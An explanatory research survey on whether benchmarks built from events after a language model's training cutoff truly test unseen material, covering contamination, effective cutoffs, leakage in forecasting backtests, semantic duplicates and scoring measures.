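# Can tests built on events after a model's training cutoff establish novelty?

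## What is a test built on events after the training cutoff?

A language model learns from text that its developer collected up to some date, called the training cutoff. A test built on events after the cutoff uses only claims or questions that arose after that date, such as who won a later election. Researchers use such tests to find out whether a system can check a new rumour or forecast an event, rather than repeat something it absorbed in training. The reasoning is that a model cannot have read about events that had not yet happened.

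### Training cutoffs and contamination

A large language model produces text by predicting one fragment at a time. Its developer trains it on a huge body of text, mostly from the web, by adjusting its internal numbers (parameters) to improve its predictions. The parameters stay fixed after training, so the date of the latest training text limits what the model can have learned. In *Dated Data*, Cheng, Marone and colleagues (2024) describe the reported cutoff as the time when developers gathered the training data. For models with open data, they could identify the last web crawl included, which was February 2023 for Falcon and June 2023 for OLMo.

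Companies publish cutoffs mainly for their users. Anthropic's *How up-to-date is Claude's training data?* gives July 2025 for Claude Haiku 4.5 and warns that a model may lack accurate information about later events. The comparison table in Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.1* (2026) instead gives February 2025 for Haiku 4.5, the date through which the model's knowledge is "most extensive and reliable". Some developers publish no cutoff, and two of the six models tested in *Novel Claim or Déjà Vu?* (He, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) had no known cutoff. Cutoffs also get later as new models are released. Anthropic's *Models overview* lists June 2026 for all four of its latest models, so a post-cutoff test of any of them can use only events from the months since.

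These tests are meant to avoid contamination, which Roberts, Thakur and colleagues (2023), in *Data Contamination Through the Lens of Time*, define as a model's exposure, during training, to examples identical or similar to those in a later evaluation. If a web page prints a problem with its solution, training on that page makes the solution a likely continuation of the problem, and the model can then produce the answer without solving the problem. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Recent Advances in Large Langauge Model Benchmarks against Data Contamination*, count reworded copies as well as exact ones. They add that test items can enter during the initial training on web text and during later tuning on smaller collections of examples.

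In *Reasoning or Memorization?*, Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) gave the model Qwen2.5-Math-7B only the first 60% of each problem in MATH-500, a public set of 500 mathematics problems. The model completed 54.6% of the problems word for word and answered 53.6% correctly. Recall is the obvious explanation, because skill at mathematics does not let anyone guess the exact wording of the rest of a question. Llama3.1-8B completed only 3.8% word for word and answered 2.4% correctly. On a new problem set released in May 2025, the Qwen model completed no problem word for word and answered 2% correctly.

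Zhang and Stadie (2026) point out in *Temporal Leakage in LLM Backtesting* that a model can learn the answer to a question about an event from ordinary writing about the outcome, even if the question itself never appeared in its training text.

### Three designs

A benchmark is a standard set of test items with known answers. In fact-checking, the items are claims that professional fact-checkers have already judged. The system searches for evidence and returns a verdict such as "supported", "refuted" or "not enough evidence". AVeriTeC, a widely used fact-checking benchmark, is static. The newest claim in the 500-claim portion that He and colleagues used dates from 31 October 2020, years before the cutoffs of current models. A dynamic benchmark adds recent items at regular intervals. *VeriTaS* (Rothermel, Kornmann and colleagues, 2026) does this every quarter. He and colleagues took the same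 approach to build a set from 901 English-language claims dating from October to December 2025. They chose those months because the latest known training cutoff among their six models was August 2025, for OpenAI's GPT-5.2.

A forecasting test can be a backtest or a live forecast. In a backtest, the researcher picks a past date, called the as-of date, and asks the model to predict events between then and now using only information available on that date. The researcher already knows the outcomes and can score the predictions immediately. In a live forecast, the model makes its prediction while the outcome is still open, so the researcher has to wait to score it. Paleka, Goel and colleagues (2025) regard the live design as the gold standard in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters*, but the wait can take months or years, which is too slow for comparing current models. Karger, Chen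 and colleagues (2024) run the live design continuously in *ForecastBench*, issuing 1,000 open questions every two weeks.

### One event, several dates

In an invented example, the town council of Norhaven is considering a tram line, and a developer has trained a model on text up to the end of June 2025.

| Date | What happens | Name of the date |
|---|---|---|
| 30 June 2025 | The developer stops collecting training text | Training cutoff |
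| 1 October 2025 | The forecaster's information is supposed to end | As-of date |
| 12 November 2025 | The council votes to build the line | Event |
| 20 November 2025 | A fact-checking site refutes a claim that the council voted no | Publication |
| 31 December 2025 | The question "Will the council approve a tram line by the end of 2025?" closes with the answer yes | Resolution |

A dynamic fact-checking benchmark includes the claim of 20 November and treats it as new to the model because it is dated after the 30 June training cutoff. In a backtest, a researcher in February 2026 tells the model that the date is 1 October 2025, lets it search only pages from before that date, and asks how probable approval is. In a live forecast, the researcher has to ask on 1 October 2025, record the probability, and check it against the outcome at the end of December.

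A newer model with a cutoff of 31 January 2026 may have read reports of the vote, so the same backtest no longer separates forecasting from memory. Researchers use the term leakage when information from after the as-of date reaches the model. Zhang and Stadie classify a question as open to leakage through training if it resolves between the as-of date and the cutoff, and as clean if it resolves after the cutoff. But a cutoff of 30 November 2025 would fall after the vote and before the formal resolution, so a tester who looked only at the resolution date would classify the Norhaven question as clean even though newspapers had already printed the answer.

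### How testers score the answers

Forecasts are probabilities, usually measured by the Brier score, which is named after G. W. Brier's 1950 article in the *Monthly Weather Review*. For a yes-or-no question, Karger and colleagues write it as (f − o)², where f is the forecast probability and o is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. A forecast of 0.8 scores (0.8 − 1)² = 0.04 if the event happens and (0.8 − 0)² = 0.64 if it does not. The tester averages the scores over all questions, and a lower average is better. A forecaster who always says 0.5 scores 0.25 whatever happens.

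Because the error is squared, forecasters get their best expected score by reporting the probability they believe. Someone who believes that an event has a probability of 0.8 and reports 0.8 expects a score of 0.8 × 0.04 + 0.2 × 0.64 = 0.16. Reporting 1.0 instead raises the expected score to 0.8 × 0 + 0.2 × 1 = 0.20, which is worse. The score also depends on the questions. If only one event in ten on the list happens, a forecaster who says 0.1 every time gets 0.09 with no insight into any single case. Two Brier scores are therefore comparable only if the questions are the same or about equally hard, and questions from before and after a cutoff may not be.

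The simplest measure of a fact-checking system is accuracy, the share of its labels that are right. When one label dominates, as in fact-checking, a system can score well by always choosing it. Only about 0.3% of the published fact-checks behind VeriTaS yield a claim that is acceptable as it stands. In a milder example with 90 false claims and 10 true ones, System A calls everything false and scores 90% accuracy. System B finds 6 of the 10 true claims but also labels 6 false ones true, so it gets 84 + 6 = 90 right and has the same accuracy.

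Macro-F1 distinguishes these systems. For each label, the tester computes precision (the share of claims given the label that should have it) and recall (the share of claims that should have the label that were given it), then combines them as F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall). Macro-F1 is the unweighted average of F1 over the labels, so a rare label counts as much as a common one. System A has an F1 of 0.95 on false claims and 0 on true ones, so its macro-F1 is 0.47. System B has 0.94 and 0.55, so its macro-F1 is 0.74. He and colleagues report both accuracy and macro-F1.

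### From temporal holdouts to live benchmarks

Separating test data from training data by date is older than chatbots. In 2021 the common practice was still to shuffle a collection of text and set part of it aside at random, so that training and test items came from the same years. In *Mind the Gap*, Lazaridou, Kuncoro and colleagues at DeepMind (2021) compared this with a temporal holdout, a test set that lies later in time than the training data. They trained one model on text up to September 2017 and another on an equal amount that included documents from 2018 and 2019, then tested both on other documents from those two years. The model trained on the earlier text had 6% to 16% higher perplexity, a standard measure of prediction error, across the three collections they used, and its disadvantage grew with each month. They recommended evaluating models on future data, partly because doing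 so "circumvents test data contamination". They knew exactly where the training text ended because they had trained the models themselves, whereas most later users of the idea have had to rely on the cutoff date a developer reports.

In *To the Cutoff... and Beyond?*, Roberts, Thakur and colleagues (2024) used the published cutoff for what they called a natural experiment. GPT-4 and GPT-3.5-Turbo both had a cutoff of September 2021, and the programming-contest site Codeforces had been releasing problems since 2010. Roberts and colleagues counted how often each problem's name appeared on GitHub, the largest public store of code, and compared that with the models' success. Before the cutoff, each step up on their logarithmic scale of GitHub mentions went with a 4.5% rise in GPT-4's odds of passing a test on that problem. After the cutoff, the relation disappeared. On Project Euler, a site of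 mathematical puzzles, GPT-4 solved some puzzles from before the cutoff and none of the 70 or so from after it. The relation with GitHub mentions is better evidence of contamination than a fall in the score alone, because copies on GitHub should help only a model that has trained on them. Still, Roberts and colleagues conceded that the mix of problems on such sites "certainly" shifts over time and that the possible causes are hard to disentangle.

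In 2024 two projects began testing models continually on material from after their training cutoffs. Jain, Han and colleagues (2024), in *LiveCodeBench*, collected programming problems from weekly contests, tagged each with its release date, and scored a model only on problems newer than its cutoff (or than the model's own release, if the developer had published no cutoff). They found that GPT-4o did considerably worse on problems from after its stated cutoff and took this as a sign that it had trained on the older ones. White, Dooley and colleagues (2024), in *LiveBench*, extended the approach to mathematics, reasoning, language and data analysis. They replace about a sixth of the questions each month, so the whole set changes in about six months, and they wait a month before publishing new questions. LiveBench's subtitle describes it as "contamination-limited", a weaker guarantee than the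 "contamination free" in LiveCodeBench's.

Researchers still compare results from before and after the cutoff. *Perish or Flourish?*, a January 2026 study of programming languages, reports that GPT-4o solved 52.0% of Java tasks from before its cutoff and 32.8% of those from after it. In Scala, its success rate fell from 35.8% to 21.6%, while in OCaml and Haskell, which are rare in training data, it was low and steady.

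### Four premises

The claim that an item from after the training cutoff must be new to the model depends on four premises, any of which can fail while the other three hold.

1. The cutoff date is right. The Norhaven test works only if no text from after 30 June 2025 went into the model. Yet developers publish cutoffs to tell users when answers may be out of date, as Paleka and colleagues observe, and do not offer them as a guarantee to testers. The date may cover only the main body of web text and leave out material that the developer used for later tuning.

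2. The later item has new content. A claim can carry a November date and concern something old. Had the fact-checking site spent 20 November on a rumour that Norhaven never had trams before, a model could have judged it from any local history. He and colleagues begin from this possibility: people make claims that revisit subjects fact-checkers have dealt with already, or that follow from facts long public.

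3. No tool supplies the answer. Many systems search the web while they work. A page that first appeared in September 2025, and that its editor updated after the vote, may still bear the September date and slip through a filter set to 1 October. In fact-checking, a search may turn up the professional verdict itself. Zhang and Stadie rule out leakage after the cutoff only for what they call a frozen model, one without search tools and without tuning on later data.

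4. The way testers chose the question does not reveal its answer. Suppose the backtest of February 2026 had asked whether Norhaven would approve a tram line before 2040. Only a yes could have settled that question fourteen years early. A model that takes into account when the test is happening, and that the tester must already hold the answer, can reply correctly without any information about Norhaven.

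## When does a model's knowledge really end?

A test built on later events needs a date after which the model knows nothing, and testers usually use the published cutoff. If the model's knowledge ends earlier, the tester discards some usable questions, but the remaining ones are still new. If it extends past the cutoff, some questions the tester counts as new may cover events the model already knows about. Most measurements so far have found that knowledge ends before the published cutoff, but their methods are poor at detecting small amounts of knowledge about later events, which can be enough to spoil a test.

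### What a published cutoff covers

Developers do not all mean the same thing by a cutoff. *FinCutBench* (Li, Wan and colleagues, 2026) compared the documentation of ten models and found that some cutoff dates refer to general knowledge, some to reliable knowledge and some to training data. Anthropic's two dates for Claude Haiku 4.5 differ for this reason, and a tester who uses the earlier one treats five months of training text as unseen. Google gives March 2026 for Gemini 3.8 Flash but adds that the model's knowledge stops at January 2025 in some domains. OpenAI gives 30 April 2026 for GPT-6 Astra, but elsewhere gives 6 August 2026 as the latest collection date for some of its training data. *FinCutBench* found no cutoff date for the four Qwen models.

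Training data can also be newer than the published cutoff, because that date may cover only pretraining, the long first stage of training on web text. Paleka and colleagues point out that the data for later tuning, such as users' ratings of the model's answers, can come from later months and contain a little information about events in that period. For example, a rated conversation about a recent election may include the result.

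Recent facts can also reach a model through the system prompt, the standing instructions that a company places before the user's first message. Paleka and colleagues cite a leaked prompt for Anthropic's Claude.ai, whose model then had a cutoff of November 2024. The prompt reportedly included the information that Donald Trump was president and was inaugurated on 20 January 2025. A company can rewrite such a prompt at any time without retraining the model.

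Researchers' lists of cutoffs do not always agree. *Approximate Recall, Approximate Forecasts* (2026) lists a cutoff of late 2024 for OpenAI's GPT-5.5, whereas Jia (2026), in *HindsightBench*, records an official date of December 2025. Asking a model for its cutoff is also unreliable. When Pęzik, Kaczyński and colleagues (2025), in *LLMLagBench*, asked OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B, it answered September 2021, almost three years before the official date of July 2024. Meta's Llama 3.1 gave the official date of December 2023, but it may have been repeating its instructions. According to *The Date You Didn't Set* (2026), the template that wraps conversations with Llama models contains that date.

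### Measuring the end of knowledge from outside

In 2024, Cheng and colleagues introduced the term "effective cutoff" for the date of the version of a source that best matches what a model has learned. To find it for Wikipedia, they collected monthly versions of 5,000 of the most edited pages, from April 2016 to April 2023. They measured how well a model predicted the opening of each version and averaged the prediction error (perplexity) by month, leaving out pages with the most extreme errors. The effective cutoff is the month with the lowest average error. The method needs the probabilities a model assigns to a given text, which companies often do not reveal, so their main results concern open models.

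Three models trained on the Pile collection had their lowest error on Wikipedia pages from March 2020, the date of the collection's Wikipedia copy. RedPajama's training data included a Wikipedia copy from March 2023, yet its error was lowest on pages from mid-2019. To find out why, Cheng and colleagues searched the training data and found that over 80% of its Wikipedia text came from versions older than 2023. New web crawls pick up many old pages, including outdated copies of Wikipedia articles on other sites, and developers' filters for removing duplicates miss many of them. FalconRW's developers excluded Wikipedia's own site, but the model still best matched Wikipedia as it stood around January 2020.

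This method finds the version that dominates the training data, which may not be the latest. RedPajama did train on the 2023 copy, so a tester who took 2019 as the end of its knowledge would be setting the date years too early. Researchers still use the method for open models. *Do Language Models Consistently Encode the Current Year?* (2026) applies it to five that Cheng and colleagues had not covered.

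Pęzik and colleagues used questions about the news to estimate when models' knowledge ends, including that of closed models. They picked widely reported stories from about 80,000 news items from 2021 to 2025 and had a language model draft about 8,400 questions. They kept the 1,713 whose answers they judged too unpredictable to work out beforehand. For example, they kept a question about the date the actor Adan Canto died but rejected one about the date of Cinco de Mayo, which is the same every year. The model that drafted the questions also graded each answer from 0 to 2, and the researchers used a statistical procedure to look for dates at which the average grade dropped abruptly.

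xAI's Grok 4 averaged about 1.7 until late 2024 and then fell, in agreement with xAI's published November 2024. GPT-OSS-120B fell in September 2023, ten months before its official cutoff. Claude Sonnet 4 fell twice, from 1.25 to 0.93 in February 2023 and to 0.05 in December 2024, a month before the date that Anthropic gives. Pęzik and colleagues suggest that double drops reflect separate phases of training. But in their results a dozen models from nine companies drop in that same February, and nine companies are unlikely to have ended a phase of training together. A shared cause is more plausible, either in the questions or in the web text that all the companies use. *NeoQA* (2025) points towards the web text, since GPT-4 Turbo's accuracy on a different set of news questions fell sharply around March 2023, nine months before its reported cutoff. That is only one model, though.

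### Knowledge behind a refusal

Pęzik and colleagues told each model to write "I don't know" rather than speculate, so a refusal lowers the grade just as ignorance does. Grades for the August 2024 version of GPT-4o dropped at the end of October 2023, in line with OpenAI's published cutoff, and the model refused 99% of questions about later events. It may have known nothing about those events, or OpenAI may have tuned it to decline questions about anything after the official cutoff.

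Paleka and colleagues got past the refusal in the same version of GPT-4o. They asked when Joe Biden met Xi Jinping in 2023, and the model replied that there was no public record of a meeting. When they added a system prompt that put its knowledge cutoff in November 2023, it correctly answered 15 November, at the Asia-Pacific summit in San Francisco. The two governments had announced the meeting only on 8 November, so if the model recalled the date, it had seen text from after its training cutoff. However, newspapers had discussed a possible visit in October, and Paleka and colleagues concede that the model could have guessed the 15th as the likeliest day. One question can't show whether the model was recalling or guessing, but a long list of such questions could, because the model would be unlikely to keep guessing correctly.

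For every month from January 2023 to September 2026, Li and colleagues wrote 200 four-option questions about financial facts that became public in that month, such as the day in August 2024 on which the S&P 500 closed lowest. The model had no search tools and had to choose an option, so blind guessing would score 25%. GPT-6 Astra scored 53.8% on the questions from January to September 2026. When the researchers allowed Astra to answer "I don't know", it did so 96.4% of the time and got only 3.5% of all the questions right. A tester who used only this second format would have concluded that Astra knew almost nothing about 2026.

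To turn the monthly scores into a date, Li and colleagues fit a curve with a high level, a straight decline and a low level, and take the first month at the low level as the boundary. Gemini 3.8 Flash and Claude Haiku 5.5 reach the low level in the months of their published cutoffs, March and June 2026 respectively. Astra reaches it in June, although its published cutoff is 30 April, so it still had more knowledge of May than of the months that followed. When Li and colleagues redrew the sample of questions 1,000 times, 97% of the runs also gave June for Astra. GPT-5.6 Sol reaches its low level in June too, four months after its official cutoff of 16 February, but this estimate is less certain because the redrawn samples give dates from March to June, and the US questions alone give March.

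Jia mostly finds the opposite, that knowledge ends before the official date. Jia gives the model only a date and asks it 20 times to recall what followed in the economy. The model's knowledge is taken to end in the last month for which it can do this at more than a minimal rate. Of seven models with official dates, five had knowledge that ended three to eight months early, one matched its date and one ran a month past it. For Claude Haiku 4.5, Jia's result is October 2024, while Li and colleagues put the boundary at February 2025. Their margin of error runs from July 2024 to April 2025, so the two results may not conflict. But the end of knowledge varies with the subject. Haiku 5.5's recall reaches its low level in March 2026 for market movements and in June for industry news.

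Jia therefore argues that testers should measure the boundary on the task they are running. In one experiment, models had to date economic snapshots from their figures alone. Jia had planned to treat snapshots from February 2025 onwards as post-cutoff for every model, and one model dated 11 of 16 of these correctly. But nine of the 17 months in that period turned out to be within the model's memory, and it dated 3 of 8 correctly from the remaining months.

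### Why knowledge thins out before the cutoff

Much of the text about an event appears months or years after it. Training data that end on 30 November 2025 can include at most eighteen days of reports on the Norhaven tram vote of 12 November. Data collected a year later may also include reports on the budget dispute and the building contract, as well as the encyclopedia article. *KoAGE* (2026), a test of Korean words that have recently entered the language, shows a similar effect. Accuracy rose by 3.5 percentage points for each year that a word had been in use by the model's cutoff, even after an adjustment for how often the word appeared in a reference collection of text. That collection only approximates the models' training data, so part of the effect of age may come from mentions that it missed.

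Older training text also competes with newer text. *ViAdminShift* (2026) tests models on Vietnam's administrative map, which the government redrew in 2025. When the prompt contained no date, 12 of 16 models gave only the old answer in at least 89% of cases, even for changes they had demonstrably learned. Such a model looks outdated unless the question names the reform. The wording of the questions may therefore explain some of the early endings that researchers have measured.

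The decline can last many months. Haiku 5.5's accuracy on the financial questions began to fall in October 2025, eight months before it reached its low level. Because models tend to know less about more recent events, scores from before and after a cutoff are also harder to compare. The low level is an average, and Li and colleagues accept that a model may still know individual facts from the months it covers. A widely reported election result, for example, can enter the training data on the last day, when the model has learned almost nothing else about that week.

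### Buffers and release dates

Paleka and colleagues recommend leaving a buffer of a few months between the published cutoff and the first test question. *OracleProto* (Ma, Ruan and colleagues, 2026) leaves none, although it calls the published date only an "operational proxy" for what a model knows. The forecasting questions in *Approximate Recall, Approximate Forecasts* close at least 19 months after every cutoff it lists, but that buffer depends on the listed cutoffs being right. If GPT-5.5's cutoff is December 2025, as Jia records, the model's buffer there shrinks from about two years to nine months.

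The release date is a safer limit. Once a company has released a model and stops changing its parameters, nothing that happens later can get into them. Testers can use this date even if the developer publishes no cutoff. They can easily verify that an open model's parameters haven't changed, because anyone can download and keep a copy. With a model that runs on the company's servers, testers rely on the company not to change it under the same name, and should record the version and the date of access. A newer system prompt or a search tool can still give the model later information, and Jia warns that several services launched in 2026 switch search on by default.

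Both remedies leave fewer questions for the test. The table uses the cutoffs and release dates that Li and colleagues took from the developers' documentation. It counts the months of events up to 30 November 2026 and assumes 200 new questions a month, the rate of Li and colleagues' benchmark. Where a developer gives only a month, the count starts at the end of that month.

| Model | Published cutoff | Release | Usable from cutoff | With a three-month buffer | From release |
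|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 16 February 2026 | 9 July 2026 | 9.5 months, 1,900 questions | 6.5 months, 1,300 | 4.7 months, 940 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | March 2026 | 2 September 2026 | 8 months, 1,600 | 5 months, 1,000 | 2.9 months, 580 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 30 April 2026 | 3 September 2026 | 7 months, 1,400 | 4 months, 800 | 2.9 months, 580 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | June 2026 | 7 October 2026 | 5 months, 1,000 | 2 months, 400 | 1.8 months, 360 |

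A three-month buffer would have been slightly too short for both OpenAI models. Astra's buffer ends on 30 July, a week before the latest collection date that OpenAI gives for some of the model's training data. Sol's ends in mid-May, but its measured knowledge may not fall to the low level until June. Starting at the release date avoids both problems. For Haiku 5.5, this excludes only 40 more questions than the buffer does, because Anthropic released the model little more than three months after its cutoff. Paleka and colleagues expected that as cutoffs moved closer to release dates, a buffer of a few months would have the same effect as waiting for the release.

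A fair comparison of all four models has to use the same questions, so the newest model determines which questions can be used, and 360 remain. With so few, chance affects the ranking more. They also cover less than eight weeks, so a backtest that starts at Haiku 5.5's release cannot show how well any of the models forecasts a year ahead. Testers can wait for more events, but by then there will be newer models to test. Some researchers instead train their own models on text up to a chosen early date, which gives them years of later events to ask about.

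## What has to be new for a test item to count as unseen?

A date after the cutoff shows only when someone published an item. The model's training text may still contain the item's wording, its proposition (what the words claim), the evidence needed to judge the proposition, or the outcome that makes it true or false. An item can be new in one of these respects and old in the others, and testers need different kinds of newness for different purposes.

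### One photograph, four captions

Suppose that in March 2014 a photographer took a picture of a flooded market square in the invented town of Eastmere, and a news agency published it with the place and date. In 2018 somebody posted it with the caption "This is the market square in Norhaven", and a fact-checking site refuted the post. A developer trains a model on text up to 30 June 2025, and in November 2025 the photograph circulates again.

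The caption "Norhaven's market place, as seen in this picture" only rewords the 2018 post, so a model that has learned the old verdict can repeat it. The caption "Norhaven's market square this morning" is about a day in November 2025, so nobody could have made that claim in 2018. But the photograph still shows Eastmere in 2014, so the agency's old record is enough to refute the caption.

The evidence for a claim can be new even when the claim and the event it describes are old. Suppose instead that the agency never recorded the place, and people have posted the picture for years as "Eastmere, March 2014" without proof. If the photographer publishes the original file with its location in November 2025, fact-checkers can confirm the claim for the first time. *No Hindsight for LLM Fact-Checkers* (Lu and Setiawan, 2026) gives a real example of evidence changing while a claim's wording stays the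 same. Facebook removed posts claiming that COVID-19 was manufactured in a laboratory, but began allowing them again on 27 May 2021 because the idea of a laboratory leak had begun to attract serious attention.

Finally, suppose somebody posts the photograph every November with the caption "Norhaven will look like this by Christmas". The words are old, but in 2025 they concern a flood that may or may not happen in the next six weeks. The model cannot have read about the outcome, though it may be able to predict it. If the square flooded before Christmas in 18 of the previous 20 years, a forecast of 0.9 requires no recent information. (Some outcomes also exist before anyone publishes them, as when a jury has picked a winner but not announced the name.)

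| Caption in November 2025 | Wording | Proposition | Evidence needed | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Norhaven's market place, as seen in this picture" | New | Old | Old | Old |
| "Norhaven's market square this morning" | New | New | Old | Old |
| "Eastmere, March 2014", unproven until the photographer publishes the file | Old | Old | New | Old |
| "Norhaven will look like this by Christmas" | Old | New | New for a verdict, old for a forecast | New |

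A benchmark that goes by publication date treats all four posts as unseen.

### What the tester wants to measure

Suppose a 1998 by-law forbids building houses on Norhaven's flood plain, and a post from November 2025 claims that anyone may build there. A model that knows the by-law can refute the post from memory. In a test of truthfulness, that counts as a success, because the tester wants to know whether the model gives people correct answers. Only the test question should be new, so that the model can't have memorised the answer key.

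The same knowledge also defeats a test of evidence retrieval, because a correct verdict doesn't show that the model can find evidence if it can judge the post without searching. He and colleagues therefore count a claim as contaminated for a model if the model already has knowledge matching the evidence that human fact-checkers used. They justify this strict rule by arguing that fact-checking systems are mainly meant to check claims about emerging events, when there is little or no public evidence. By their definition, "Norhaven's market square this morning" is contaminated for any model that knows where the photograph came from.

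By contrast, a forecaster estimating whether the council will permit houses on the flood plain by March 2026 is expected to know and consider the by-law, along with everything else that was public on the as-of date. Only the outcome and any later news that points to it have to be unknown.

*LiveFact* (Xu, Jin and colleagues, 2026) combines two of these standards in one benchmark. A language model wrote 4,392 claims about 737 news events from November 2025, and human reviewers checked them. Each claim comes with evidence that ends three days before the event, on the day of the headline, or three days after it. In the first scoring mode, the correct label is the final truth, whatever evidence the model received. In the second, the correct label is "ambiguous" whenever a human expert could not have decided from the evidence so far. A model that remembers how a story ended and answers "fake"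 when its evidence ends three days before the event can therefore be right in the first mode and wrong in the second.

The reviewers could label 694 of the claims real or fake with evidence from three days before the event, and 2,903 with evidence up to three days after it. So a sizeable minority needed no news of the event itself, even though the claims were written about that month's headlines. Lu and Setiawan favour the stricter scoring for fact-checkers in general, arguing that a working fact-checker never has hindsight.

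### When only the wording is new

The most detailed experiments on whether rewording a training example makes it harder use programming exercises and logic puzzles. *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization* (Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues, 2026) defines a semantic duplicate as a training text that differs from a test item on the surface but has the same core, so that learning to solve one is enough to solve the other. For example, one exercise in MBPP, a set of short Python tasks, is to write a function that flattens a nested list. The training data of the open model Olmo 3 contained a different function that does the same job. A harder problem also counts as a duplicate if its solution covers the test item.

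To find out how common such duplicates are, Spiesberger and colleagues searched all the data used to tune Olmo 3 after pretraining and a random 1% of the pretraining text, about 260 gigabytes in total. They converted each text into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its content, and picked out the training texts closest to each test item. Google's Gemini 3 Flash judged whether these were duplicates, and the stronger Gemini 3 Pro rechecked those it flagged. The researchers found at least one duplicate for every MBPP exercise and for 76% of the 468 problems from the contest site Codeforces.

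Spiesberger and colleagues call these shares lower bounds because they searched only part of the data and the judge missed some duplicates that they had identified by hand. But false matches could also make the shares too high. A problem counts as having a duplicate if the judges accept even one of a hundred or more texts, and in the check by hand Gemini 3 Flash wrongly accepted up to 5.5% of non-duplicates. Even a 1% error rate would produce at least one false match among 100 unrelated texts 63% of the time. The MBPP result looks reliable, since about 40% of the closest texts were duplicates, far more than errors could explain. The Codeforces figure is less certain because duplicates of those problems are much rarer.

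Developers try to remove test items from their training data, mostly by deleting texts that share long runs of words or characters with the test items. Spiesberger and colleagues applied several published filters to the duplicates they had found. No single filter removed more than 6.5%, and all the filters together removed 11% of the Codeforces duplicates and 0.6% of the MBPP duplicates.

To measure the effect on scores, they then divided each benchmark in half, trained Olmo 3 further on exact or semantic duplicates of one half, and tested it on the original items of both halves. The duplicates came with worked solutions by Claude Opus 4.5. As a control, they trained the model on the non-duplicate texts closest to the test items. Besides MBPP, they used the murder mysteries in MuSR and the logic grids in ZebraLogic. For MuSR, they wrote new stories around the same clues. For ZebraLogic, the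 table gives the result with paraphrased puzzles. Where a cell has two figures, the first is accuracy on the half with duplicates in the training data and the second is accuracy on the other half.

| Benchmark | Before | Exact duplicates | Semantic duplicates | Similar texts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MuSR | 66.0% | 87.9% / 87.3% | 85.8% / 86.2% | 65.3% to 68.6% |
| MBPP | 46.4% | 63.0% / 48.8% | 55.1% / 53.6% | 48.8% |
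| ZebraLogic | 36.9% | 48.4% / 43.4% | 39.2% / 36.2% | 22.9% |

Semantic duplicates raised accuracy on MuSR by about 20 percentage points, as much as exact duplicates did. But accuracy rose equally on the half without duplicates, so the model had become better at this kind of mystery rather than just learning the answers to particular ones. Spiesberger and colleagues call this shallow generalisation, because accuracy on TrueDetective, a different set of detective puzzles, stayed at about 28%. That is weak evidence, since the model was close to guessing on TrueDetective from the start. The gains on MBPP carried over to HumanEval, another programming benchmark, where accuracy rose from 55% to 67%. The ZebraLogic results are hard to interpret because Olmo 3's original training data already contained exact copies of about half the puzzles, an error that its developers have since corrected.

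The control with similar texts suggests that a similar topic alone is not enough to raise a score. The control is more convincing for MBPP than for MuSR, because even the closest texts in Olmo 3's data were not very similar to the MuSR mysteries.

In a further experiment, Spiesberger and colleagues used a more realistic rate of duplication. From the MBPP search, they estimated that about 4 in 10,000 training examples duplicate any given exercise. They mixed semantic duplicates of half the MuSR mysteries into ordinary tuning data, at that rate for each mystery, and trained three models. Accuracy rose by 13 to 17 points on the duplicated half and by 10 to 11 points on the other half, compared with training on clean data. The rate is realistic for simple Python exercises, but Olmo 3's tuning data contained no duplicates of MuSR. The experiment also duplicated 125 mysteries at once, so mysteries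 made up 5% of the training examples.

On the duplicated mysteries, Qwen3-8B scored 60% after clean training, 74% after training on semantic duplicates and 99% after training on exact copies. Rewording prevented most of the recall, but the model still did better than after clean training. *LastingBench* (2025) also reports that newer models such as Qwen3 lost much of their accuracy when GPT-4o rephrased the questions. So an item that is new only in wording is a better test than an exact copy, but a tester cannot treat it as unseen. Fresh items in a familiar style may also be easier than they look, as the unduplicated mysteries were. A dynamic benchmark that adds the same kind of item every month could have this problem.

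Exact copies are also easier to detect than semantic duplicates. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) describes a model, ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base, that answers the first test question of the MMLU benchmark and then writes out the next three in order. A model trained on semantic duplicates might not reproduce test questions in this way.

None of the benchmarks in the soft contamination experiments contains dated news events, so the results may not apply to tests built on such events. A model trained on a duplicate of a programming exercise learns a method that helps with many other exercises, whereas an old fact-check of the flood photograph gives it a verdict that is of little use beyond that photograph.

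Xu, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *SSA*, came closer with an experiment on real political claims. They used LIAR2, a set of about 23,000 statements that professional fact-checkers had rated on a six-step scale from true to "pants on fire", and trained nine models further on different kinds of related text. The largest, Qwen2.5-72B, rated 29% of the test statements correctly before this training, 33% after training on general news and research about misinformation, and 51% after training on the test statements with their ratings. Training on related text therefore helped it far less than training on the answers. The smallest Qwen model gained 12 points from related text, but it started at 16%, no better than guessing among six labels, and may mainly have learned how to respond. Neither group trained a model on reworded fact-checks, which would be the closest parallel to the reposted photograph.

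### New questions about old facts

A test of truthfulness can use old facts as long as its questions are new. In *Benchmark Inflation*, Haimes, Wenner and colleagues (2024) developed a way to measure how much a public benchmark's score depends on models having already seen its questions. Ideally, the benchmark's creators would have kept some questions secret from the start, but they usually haven't, so Haimes and colleagues write a new set, called a retro-holdout, that matches the original as closely as possible.

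They did this for part of TruthfulQA, a public benchmark of questions that people often get wrong because of popular misconceptions. They accepted the new set only once it had passed four tests:

- Three models from before TruthfulQA's release scored about the same on both sets.
- A language model trained to tell the sets apart did so with 54% accuracy, where guessing gives 50%.
- People who saw two old questions and a new one picked out the new one 31% of the time, where guessing gives 33%.
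- A statistical comparison of the questions' embeddings found no significant difference between the sets.

Haimes and colleagues then tested 20 newer models. Some scored up to 16 percentage points lower on the new questions than on the old ones. GPT-4 lost 11 points and GPT-3.5 lost 13. Both sets concern long-known facts, so a lack of recent knowledge cannot explain these gaps. Exposure to TruthfulQA is the most likely cause, but the new questions may also be harder in a way that tests on the older models could not detect, because those models were weak and the margin of error for two of them was 7 to 8 points. TruthfulQA may also have used up the best-known misconceptions, which newer models could have learned about from ordinary web pages.

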